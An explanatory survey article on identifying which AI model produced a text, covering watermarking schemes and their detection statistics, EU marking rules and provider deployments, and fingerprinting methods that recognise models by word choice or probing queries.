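# Identifying which AI produced an output: watermarks, behavioural fingerprints and attestation

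## What it means to identify the AI behind an output

AI output attribution means working out which AI model produced a given text, piece of code or reply from an online service. The outputs mostly come from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most people use these models through a provider, the company or person that runs a model and returns its outputs. As the models improve, their text gets harder to tell from human text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) argues that once the two have mixed without reliable markers, separating them may be nearly impossible. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required providers in its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* both present text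 marking as a response to that requirement.

Take an invented case. A customer of an online pharmacy combines two medicines, falls ill, and produces a 300-word answer which, the customer says, came from the pharmacy's chat assistant. All that survives is a copy pasted into an email. The pharmacy bought the assistant from a software firm, and the software firm pays a provider for a named model, which it reaches through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another). The pharmacy doubts that its assistant wrote the text at all. "Which AI wrote this?" sounds like a single question, but at least five different claims are in play:

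- Some AI wrote the text.
- A given company's model was involved.
- One exact version of that model wrote it.
- This computation answered this customer's request with these words.
- This person or company is responsible.

### Why the claims come apart

Showing that some AI wrote the text would be of limited help to the customer, who could have produced the answer with any chatbot. Firms such as Pangram sell detectors that look for signs of machine-written prose. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" as one such sign. Attributing text to a particular provider is a stricter test, as Song and Shahabi point out, because it has to separate that provider's text from other companies' machine text as well as from human writing.

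Evidence that an AI was involved in producing a text does not show that the AI was its author. Anthropic says that its mark cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant runs on Claude and a test finds Claude's mark in the email. The assistant may have written the answer, or the customer may have drafted it and asked Claude to rewrite it.

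The exact version matters because the software firm paid for a particular model. A positive test for a company's mark may not show which version produced the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists nineteen models that support text marking, but the published description of the test concerns Claude in general. A provider may also serve a different or degraded model under the advertised name, which is called model substitution. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, including routing requests to a smaller model when traffic is heavy and running a copy with less precise numbers. Each saves the provider money, and a client cannot detect substitution from the visible text alone when it happens at low rates. Some models are also free to download, so correctly identifying the version may not show who ran it.

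The claim about the computation concerns a particular event. The right model could have written those 300 words in reply to a question about a different pair of medicines, or under hidden instructions that the pharmacy never approved. To rule this out, evidence has to link the model, its instructions, the request and the reply. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a signed statement, roughly that a fixed model, given fixed inputs and instructions, produced this output. The medical advice could still be wrong even if such a statement were sound.

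No test of the text can establish who is responsible for it. Anthropic says its mark holds nothing about the user and does not change who owns an output or who is legally responsible for it. OpenAI similarly warns that the signals in files from its models do not identify who created the content or why. In the pharmacy case, responsibility would depend on things like who configured the assistant and what warnings it displayed. The strength of evidence needed also depends on the use. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that an internal flag, a content label, an enforcement action and a legal attribution call for different thresholds.

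Song and Shahabi propose judging practical methods against an ideal ledger, a complete log of every prompt a provider has received and every response its model has returned. They accept that such a ledger is unrealistic. In the simplest version, a string is attributable to the provider if it appears word for word in one of the responses. But even a perfect ledger would contain "take one tablet daily" many times, so finding that phrase there would hardly show that a pharmacist had copied it from a machine. Finding all 300 words of the pharmacist's text there would be much stronger evidence.

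### How much evidence a text can hold

Those two findings differ because of how language models write. A model works in tokens, each a word or word fragment. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, uses the example "The capital of Germany is", which the software first converts into five numbers, one per token. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Song and Shahabi stress that the random draw is separate from the explicit forecast, which is fixed once the preceding text is fixed. With human writing, there is no explicit forecast to inspect.

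Some draws involve a real choice and some do not. After "The weather today was cold and", in Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" would both do. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. Entropy measures the amount of choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, use the standard formula, in which one multiplies each token's probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

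H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is in bits. If "overcast" and "grey" each have probability one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If one word has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If a single word is certain, the entropy is zero.

To see why this limits the evidence, suppose a secret rule settles every choice between two equally likely words. A writer who doesn't know the rule but chooses between the same two words will match it half the time, so one match means little. Twenty in a row would happen by luck about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). After "Principia", however, everyone who knows the title writes the same next word, so matches there provide no evidence, however many there are. Practical schemes may gather evidence more slowly than this rule because some deliberately leave part of each choice to chance, which Bhattacharyya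 and Bonnerjee note may weaken the statistical signal.

Free prose can be worded in many ways. A 300-word text is about 400 tokens, at the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token. At one bit per token, there would be 2⁴⁰⁰ equally likely versions of it, a number with 121 digits. Aaronson makes this point in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* when he describes nearly every output as a sample from a cloud of exponentially many possibilities, all about equally good. At 0.08 bits per token, the same text would hold only 32 bits. Code and fixed facts are closer to this lower figure. In an extreme case from *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025), a model asked for Shakespeare's most famous saying has one best response, "To be, or not to be", and marking it would be meaningless. The pharmacy text probably falls in between, since its drug names and doses allow little choice but its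 explanations allow a good deal.

This ceiling strictly applies only to evidence that someone adds through the random draws. Recognising a model by its habits depends on how much the candidate models differ. If one model almost always opens an answer with "Certainly" and another with "Sure", a reader can tell them apart quite well by that word, even though each has low entropy at that step. Where the facts determine the wording, both limits apply, because every competent model writes the same thing.

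### Keys, hashes and signatures

A secret key here is a long random number that only its holder knows. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and with a sound function there is no practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A watermarking program can hash the key with the last few words of the text and use the resulting numbers in place of ordinary random ones when it picks the next token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but its holder can compute them again later and compare them with the text.

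A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) applies this to API replies. The provider, or another party the client trusts, hashes the request, hashes the reply, and signs the two hashes together. If anyone alters a word of either, the check fails. According to Guan, a valid signature shows that a trusted signer vouched for that pairing of request and reply, but not which model weights (the numbers that make up a model) ran, whether hidden instructions existed, or whether the reply was true.

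Anyone can verify a signature, but checking a private watermark requires its secret key, so outsiders depend on the provider's detector or on what the provider reports. Phan and colleagues call this a trust bottleneck and describe research on watermarks that third parties could verify without learning the key.

### Two error rates

A test for a source can go wrong by naming it when it should not, or by missing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, give the usual definitions:

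- The false positive rate is the number of texts that the test wrongly assigns to the source, divided by the number of tested texts that are not from it.
- The detection rate is the number of texts that the test correctly assigns to the source, divided by the number of tested texts that are from it. Liu and colleagues use the name "true positive rate".

A detection rate is informative only alongside a false positive rate, since a test that flags every text detects every marked one. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's published results, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, it would find the mark in about 950 of 1,000 marked psychology passages of 400 tokens, the length of the pharmacy text, and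 would wrongly flag about 10 of 1,000 unmarked passages if it met its target. OpenAI described detection as substantially lower for mathematics, where word choice is less free.

The probability that a flagged text came from the model also depends on how common the model's text is among the texts tested, so neither figure gives that probability by itself. Researchers also disagree about which texts should count as "not from the source". Watermark researchers usually promise only that their detector will rarely flag text produced independently of the key. Song and Shahabi consider this too narrow, because people now read and reuse machine text all the time, so their own writing may not be independent of it.

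### What an investigator may hold

The pharmacy has only the text. It can study the wording, or ask a company to test for its watermark, if the company is willing. Anthropic currently limits its text detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses with legal duties of their own. A negative result would not rule out the assistant, because the passage may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, or the model may predate the watermarking.

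An investigator who has access to a suspect model as well as the text can prompt the model and compare its answers with the disputed text. Access ranges from sending prompts through an API to examining the weights. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to candidate tokens, and these can be much stronger evidence than the text. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that these values obey a geometric constraint particular to each model. A checker who holds some parameters of the model's final layer can therefore identify the source from a single generation step, whereas methods that work from text need many. However, a disputed email contains no log-probabilities, and the model behind the API may have changed since the email was written.

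With a signed hash of the request and reply, the pharmacy could check the customer's copy directly. But someone must have made the hash when the reply was generated, and the copy must match exactly. If the customer's email program changed a line break or dropped a sentence, the check would fail even if every remaining word were genuine. Records attached to files can also be lost. Anthropic warns that format conversion, re-saving or a screenshot can strip the signed note from a file that Claude produced.

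### Three camps

Proponents of watermarking want providers to use a secret key to put a statistical pattern into a model's word choices, and to test for the pattern later with that key. The provider has to cooperate before the text exists, because the software adds the pattern as it generates the text. Whoever holds the key also has to cooperate when a dispute arises.

Fingerprinting methods identify a model by regularities in its text or answers, usually without any added mark. They require no advance preparation, but the investigator needs reference samples from each candidate model or access to it. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting conclusions as generally probabilistic, without a cryptographic guarantee. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), some methods choose the most similar candidate. Such a rule will name a model even when the true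 source is not among the candidates.

Advocates of attestation want the computation itself to produce evidence. An attestation is a statement of what software ran and what it returned, whose signature traces back to a key held by a chip. The provider must run the model on suitable hardware at the moment of the request, and the investigator must trust the chip's maker. A plain signed record needs only the provider's signature, but Song objects that the provider is the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. Song instead proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation took place as stated and reveals nothing else about it. The investigator then doesn't need to trust the chip's maker, but the provider must still publish a cryptographic commitment to its model beforehand and record data from the computation while the model answers.

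## The case for watermarking text as it is generated

A watermark is a pattern in the model's word choices, so copying the text copies the watermark too. If someone pasted the pharmacy assistant's answer into an email, a signed note attached to the original file would be lost, but the watermark would remain. Anthropic says Claude's watermark stays with copied text and may persist through some editing.

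Supporters also argue that watermarking doesn't make text worse for readers. Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which runs in Google's Gemini models and which Anthropic adapted for Claude. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. According to Anthropic, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that the live comparison covered nearly twenty million responses, but that Google ran it and published only aggregate results, so nobody outside the company has validated it.

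The best argument for watermarking is probably its error rate. Software that looks for machine-sounding prose makes more mistakes on people who write like machines, and OpenAI withdrew its own tool of this kind in 2023, citing low accuracy. Someone who writes without a watermark's secret key will match it only by luck, however mechanical their style, so the provider can choose a false positive rate and then work out how closely a text must match the key to count as watermarked.

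In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026) add that a deployed watermark should preserve the model's probabilities, keep repeated answers varied, add very little delay, and work with a common method of speeding up models. They also value watermarks as a defence against unauthorised distillation, since a mark can pass into a model trained on marked text. No scheme meets all of these demands easily, and the designs below differ mainly in which one they give up.

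### Red and green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple way to mark text. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount and then draws the next token as usual. The lists change from step to step, so the same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without the model.

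Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A writer without the key would choose about 100 green tokens out of 200, give or take about 7. A detector that flags any 200-token text with 117 or more green tokens would have a false positive rate of about 1%.

The boost can make the text worse because it changes which words the model picks. If the software adds 2 to the score of each green token, it multiplies that token's odds by e², or about 7.4. When "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the two are equally likely, the choice becomes 88 to 12, and no reader would mind. But if the right word is red with a 99% chance of being picked, and a wrong word with the remaining 1% is green, the boost raises the wrong word's chance to about 7%.

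Researchers call a watermark distortion-based if it changes the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. In prose, this usually causes a modest increase in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Code is more easily damaged. Nemecek and colleagues cite a study in which a distortion-based watermark, applied at every token, lowered the share of programs that passed their tests. Restricting the watermark to high-entropy tokens largely fixed the problem.

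### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson's scheme doesn't change the probabilities, only the source of the random numbers. He devised it at OpenAI in 2022 but never published a paper about it, because by the time he started writing one, researchers seemed to have already taken up the idea and moved on. It's usually called the Gumbel-max watermark, after a standard method for drawing random samples.

At each step, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to give every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model gave to the candidate, the software picks the token with the largest value of

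r^(1/p)

Suppose that "overcast" has probability 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4, and that their numbers in this context are 0.5 and 0.7. Then "overcast" gets 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "grey" gets 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the software writes "grey".

The exponent penalises unlikely tokens by exactly the amount needed to preserve the model's original probabilities. Sander and colleagues explain it as a race in which each candidate runs a lane of random length −ln r at speed p, where ln is the natural logarithm. With lengths drawn this way, each candidate finishes first with probability p. Over many contexts, "overcast" therefore wins 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

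Schemes with this property are called distortion-free. The name slightly overstates the guarantee, which is an average over all possible keys, whereas a provider uses one key or a few. With a single fixed key, Aaronson's rule always makes the same choice after the same words, so a user who repeated a question or pressed "try again" would get the same answer.

Repetition within a text causes a smaller version of the same problem. If the last few tokens have occurred before, the software reuses the same random numbers. Sander and colleagues found such repeats at 16% of positions in long reasoning on general questions and at 34% on programming problems. One remedy is to draw ordinary random numbers at the later occurrences, which leaves those tokens unmarked.

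### Working the test

To test a text, the detector recomputes r for each token that appears in it and gives the token a score of −ln(1−r). A token with r = 0.5 scores 0.69, one with r = 0.7 scores 1.2, and one with r = 0.99 scores 4.6. In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score is exactly 1. Marked text scores higher because tokens with large r tend to win. The detector adds up the scores:

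S = Σ −ln(1−r)

For n unmarked tokens, S follows the Gamma(n, 1) distribution, which has mean n and standard deviation √n. Sander and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a cat falling asleep in the sun. Its ten scored tokens add up to 23.9, compared with an average total of 10 for unmarked text. The probability that unmarked text would reach 23.9 is 0.00046, or about 1 in 2,200.

For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that unmarked text exceeds one time in a hundred:

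| Tokens | Average sum, unmarked text | Threshold at 1% | Required excess per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 234 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 400 | 448 | 0.12 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,695 | 0.06 |

Longer texts need less excess per token because random variation partly cancels out. Doubling the length doubles the watermark's signal, but the random spread grows only with the square root of the length. The threshold is roughly 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the excess per token needs to be about 2.33/√n. A text four times as long can therefore be marked half as strongly and still reach the threshold.

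The excess score from a marked token depends on the token's entropy. Under Aaronson's rule, a choice between two equally likely words scores 1.5 on average, so 200 of them would total about 300, far above the threshold of 234. When one word has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average score is only about 1.05, so 200 tokens would total about 210 and the test would usually miss them. It would take about 2,300 such tokens for the average total to reach the threshold for that length. A completely forced token, like "Mathematica" after "Principia", scores 1 on average whether or not the software marked the text, so it adds only noise.

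If half of the pharmacy email's 400 tokens are fifty-fifty choices and half are forced, the expected sum is 500. That is well above the threshold of 448, so the test would find the mark nearly every time. But a 1% false positive rate may be too high for an accusation. If the provider wants one false alarm in a million, the threshold for 400 tokens rises to about 502, and the test would miss the mark slightly more than half the time.

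These calculations assume that the scores of unmarked tokens are independent, which is only roughly true of real text. A repeated phrase would repeat its score, so detectors count each combination of token and preceding words only once. Even then, Sander and colleagues say that no such formula is exact in practice. They based their own thresholds on the highest scores among 10,000 unmarked answers, each scored under ten keys.

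### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text avoids identical answers by leaving part of each choice to ordinary chance. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, sometimes including the same word more than once. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each word a number, called a g-value. It then compares the candidates in a knockout tournament, where the one with the higher g-value advances. More rounds give the key more influence. The detector recomputes the g-values of the words in a text and averages them.

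The smallest possible tournament has two candidates and one round, with g-values that here are either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Unmarked text has an average g-value of 0.5. When two words are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time, and the winner then has an average g-value of 0.75. The other half of the time, both candidates are the same word, so the tournament has no effect and the average stays at 0.5. Marked tokens at such choices therefore average 0.625. When one word has probability 0.99, the two candidates almost always match, and the average drops to 0.505.

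The g-values make no word more likely in the long run, so this version is distortion-free. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, which gives a stronger signal and behaves more like the red and green lists. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's live comparison used only the distortion-free setting, which guarantees equal quality by design. Anthropic says its own version changes only the source of randomness, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check how strong it is or whether it leaves low-entropy tokens unmarked.

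### Entropy budgets

OpenAI's textGrain lets the provider set the trade-off between detection and variety through a budget, β, the fraction of each token's entropy that the key may supply. With β at one half, the key would supply half a bit of a one-bit choice and fresh randomness would supply the rest. The method builds on earlier work on watermarking low-entropy text, including *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025), which identifies coding as a particularly hard case.

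As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random numbers. The table has one row per block and a fixed number of columns. An optimisation then links blocks to columns so that large numbers come up as often as the budget allows, while each block keeps its original probability. The software takes one column and uses fresh randomness to draw a block and a token within it. The detector looks up the table entry for each token in the text, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the same −ln(1−r) scores as before.

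Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that OpenAI's textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme when little of the mark is left. They consider a text of n tokens in which only a share n^(−a) still carries the mark, and the chance of any word other than the most likely one is about n^(−b). For long texts, Aaronson's mark is detectable when 2a + b is below 1, while textGrain with a fixed number of columns requires 2a + 2b to be below 1. If a and b are both 0.3, Aaronson's sum is 0.9 and textGrain's is 1.2, so only Aaronson's mark would be detectable. They trace the loss to the fixed columns. Their toy scheme with the same budget stays detectable where textGrain does not. These results are about very long texts, so they don't give a detection rate for a 300-word email.

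Meta's first scheme, TextSeal, used two keys and picked one at random for each token. This restored variety, but the detector had no record of which key was picked and had to average the scores from both, which halved the signal but reduced the noise by a factor of only √2. TextSeal2 merges the two keys into one set of random numbers, blends in some fresh noise, and runs Aaronson's race on the result. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy its key removes. A provider that wants more varied answers therefore has to accept weaker evidence, and better engineering can only bring a scheme closer to this limit.

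### Marks that carry a message

The schemes described so far test only whether text matches a given key. Multi-bit watermarks also carry a payload, a short message such as a model version or an account identifier. The message determines which key the software uses, or how it divides the vocabulary, and the detector picks the message that best fits the text. Five bits are enough to distinguish 32 model versions. In the pharmacy case, such a mark could help show which version wrote the answer, or which firm's account it came from.

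The payload has to share the same limited entropy, and each additional possible payload adds another chance of a false match. If a provider gave each of 1,000 business customers a separate key and tested an unmarked text against all of them at a 1% false positive rate each, about ten keys would match by chance. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each key would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000. For 200 tokens under Aaronson's rule, that raises the threshold from 234 to about 266.

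SynthID-Text as published carries no payload. Nemecek and colleagues observe that no external test can distinguish one shared key from separate keys for each customer, so outsiders still have to trust Anthropic that Claude's watermark contains no information about the user.

### Detection on unedited text

OpenAI's detection rates for psychology passages were about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. OpenAI also says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI's documents contain no numbers for that comparison.

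Nemecek and colleagues ran the most careful outside test of SynthID-Text's effect on quality. They couldn't test Gemini or Claude, so they applied the open-source code, in its distortion-free setting, to two downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated a marked answer and an unmarked one from the same random seed, then a second unmarked answer from a different seed to measure how much unmarked answers differ from each other. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples each. Before starting, they set the largest difference that would still count as equivalence.

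Marked prose did about as well as unmarked prose on every measure. Perplexity fell by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed alone moved it by 1.5% on Llama. A language model judging pairs of answers blind preferred the marked one 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, counting ties as half. Results for code were mixed. On Gemma, 61.8% of marked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of marked programs passed, against 63.8% of unmarked ones, a drop that is hard to explain by chance. A distortion-free scheme shouldn't lower the pass rate on average across keys, but a particular set of keys may do badly on a particular set of problems.

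Detection rates were much lower than OpenAI's. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose answers on both models, and in 59% (Gemma) and 56% (Llama) of 400-token ones. For code, Nemecek and colleagues report the probability that a watermarked sample scores higher than an unmarked one, which would be 0.5 if the detector were guessing. It was 0.55 and 0.57 for code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, and most of the rest were short.

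The two sets of results share only the passage lengths and the nominal error rate, so they don't show that textGrain is about twice as good as SynthID-Text at 200 tokens. OpenAI tested textGrain with its own detector and chose psychology passages, where wording is fairly free. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two small models answering general questions. Their detector averages the g-values, although the public code also includes a trained one. They set their threshold from the unmarked answers in the experiment, while OpenAI's 1% is a target.

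Sander and colleagues compared the schemes on the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. For prose, they adjusted the schemes so that their answers were equally varied. They also tested speculative decoding, a common time-saving method in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a drafted token, earlier schemes mark its replacement with a different key or not at all.

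| Scheme | Prose, 200 tokens | Prose with speculative decoding, 200 tokens | Code, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | 39% |
| textGrain (Meta's version) | 89% | 67% | 46% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | 55% |

Meta's researchers were testing their own scheme, and they had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's report because its code is not public. With the report's method for speculative decoding, they got 84% instead of 67%, but generation became slightly less efficient. With those reservations, textGrain and SynthID-Text look about equally detectable on ordinary prose.

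The 89% for SynthID-Text is also hard to reconcile with the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues found at a laxer error rate. The teams used different models, detectors and watermark strengths, and nobody has worked out how much each difference matters. The lower figure is therefore a poor guide to the method's best performance, and neither figure measures how well Google's or Anthropic's detector works in use. Length probably explains some of the gap on code, since fewer than one in a hundred of the Gemma code samples reached 200 tokens.

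Detection can also improve if another language model estimates how much choice there was at each token, so that the test can give less weight to tokens where there was little. For TextSeal2 and textGrain on prose, this raised detection at 200 tokens to 97%. On competition mathematics problems with speculative decoding, even the best scheme, TextSeal2, still detected only 41% of answers at 2,048 tokens.

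### What providers have deployed, and who can check

OpenAI had a text watermark in 2024 but decided not to release it. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported that the company worried marking would harm people who used its models for benign purposes, particularly non-English speakers. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI also said at the time that users could remove the mark and that, at a large scale, even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags.

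OpenAI's concern about non-native English speakers was that they rely more on AI for help with their English. Even a perfectly accurate detector would therefore flag them more often, for something that may be quite innocent. Studies have also found that software which judges writing style wrongly flags non-native writers more often, but that finding doesn't carry over directly to watermark tests, which ignore style.

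OpenAI reversed course on 5 October 2026 in response to the EU's marking rule, while still calling text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The three providers now differ a good deal in what they mark:

| Provider | Scheme | Text that carries the mark | Who can test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool tests Gemini's text |
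| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide, including through cloud partners | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; elsewhere, API customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

Google has published SynthID-Text's code, including a detector that can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no, but testing text from Gemini would require Google's keys. Anthropic's preview is open to law enforcement, news media, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as the regulators, fact-checkers and researchers mentioned earlier. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark. In an explainer updated on 6 November, Timewell (2026) could not confirm that the mark had reached individual ChatGPT users.

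Some of these details could decide the pharmacy case. Claude users cannot turn the mark off, but Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry it if a developer has changed the settings that control how random the word choices are. If the assistant ran on an OpenAI model through the API, its text would be marked only if the software firm had switched watermarking on.

Whether a text carries a watermark also depends on when it was generated. Models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from the first day. Systems already on the market, which included most of the chatbots people used that summer, had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Anthropic added text marks to older models over the autumn, with some versions on Amazon's cloud service due by 10 November. For Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5,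 its November list still showed only one of the three kinds of marking it tracks: marks in text from Anthropic's own products, marks in text from cloud partners, and signed notes in files. The grace period is now over, but text that an older model produced before its provider added the mark will never have one.

Companies have been slower to provide access to detectors than to mark text. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, published on the day of the deadline, Byrne (2026) reported that the large companies were still struggling to let people check text for their marks. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

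## The case for recognising a model by its behaviour

A lot of disputed text carries no watermark. Nearly four years of ChatGPT's answers predate OpenAI's watermark, and anyone can download an open model and run it without one. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, expect that some developers will never comply with watermarking, especially open-source and malicious ones. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* that an owner cannot add a watermark to a model that has already leaked.

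Supporters of fingerprinting reply that nobody needs to add anything, because models already write and answer differently. These differences are large enough to measure, even though most language models share a basic design, learn by predicting the next token, and train on overlapping collections of web text. An investigator can look for them in text that already exists, such as the pharmacy customer's email (passive fingerprinting), or put questions to a suspect model and examine the answers (active fingerprinting).

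### Recognising a model from text alone

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all now several generations old. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier correctly identified which of the five models wrote a test answer 97.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

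To find out what gave the models away, Sun and colleagues stripped different kinds of information from the answers and trained a new classifier on what remained:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
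| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is in word choice. A much simpler program that looked only at the words and word pairs in an answer was still right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall". Claude favoured "according to" and "based on", and used "the" and "and" much less often than the others. Content matters too, since a classifier trained on paraphrased answers was right 91.4% of the time.

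These results are fairly encouraging for the pharmacy. Pasting an answer into a plain email removes the formatting, but the classifier is almost as accurate without it. Accuracy improves little beyond about 256 tokens, and the email has about 400. The classifier was right about half the time from the first token alone, so the investigator would lose some evidence if the customer had deleted an opening "Certainly!".

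The classifiers also worked on unfamiliar prompts. In a version of the experiment with four smaller, downloadable models, a classifier scored 96.3% on prompts from the collection it was trained on and 92.4% on prompts from real users. Changing how a model samples its words made almost no detectable difference to its style, so a provider's choice of sampling settings shouldn't hide the model.

Closely related models are much harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. For the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions alone, it was only 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

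Code may suit fingerprinting better than it suits watermarking. Its low entropy leaves few places to embed a watermark, but two models can still have different habits where the code could be written in more than one way. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one classifier could tell GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's with more than 97% accuracy, even though OpenAI made both models.

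Attribution is less accurate when the model only edits text. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested classifiers on academic abstracts that language models had polished. The classifiers could tell two models apart about 80% to 90% of the time, but accuracy was only about 60% with four models and fell further with more. They also fairly often misclassified human writing as a model's. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites recent results in which attribution did not transfer reliably from one language to another.

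### Why a closed list helps

All of these experiments used closed lists, where the true source is always one of the candidates and the classifier only has to pick the nearest match. Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when the true source is missing. They trained a classifier on five of six models (their original five chat models plus Microsoft's Phi-4) and gave it answers from the sixth. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also tended to attribute answers from Claude and Gemini to ChatGPT when each of those was left out. So a classifier with an incomplete list can repeatedly name the same wrong model, without the scattered guesses that might alert an investigator to the problem.

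A short list of candidates is sometimes justified. If the software firm's invoices show that it paid for two models that month, and everyone agrees that the assistant wrote the email, the classifier only has to choose between those two. But if the customer could have got the text from any chatbot, or written it without one, there is no clear place to end the list.

### Questioning the suspect model

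Asking a model to identify itself works badly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models could give their own name and almost none could give their exact version. Some gave a competitor's name, usually because they had been trained on that competitor's outputs. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, identified itself as an OpenAI model. Whoever deploys a model can also instruct it to give a false name.

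Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that sends eight fixed queries to an application and passes the answers to a small classifier. A good query gets responses that differ between models but stay similar for any one model, whatever hidden instructions its deployer has added. To train and test the tool, they simulated many applications built on 42 model versions. They varied the hidden instructions, the randomness and the use of retrieved documents, and kept the test settings separate from the training settings.

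LLMmap identified the correct version 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only the first three queries. This is harder than picking among five chat models because the 42 versions included several from the same families. The high accuracy probably depends a lot on the investigator's freedom to choose the questions. The pharmacy email, by contrast, contains one answer to one question, which nobody chose to help identify the model.

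LLMmap also confused closely related models. Its accuracy was only about 85% for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused that model with versions that other developers had fine-tuned, or trained further.

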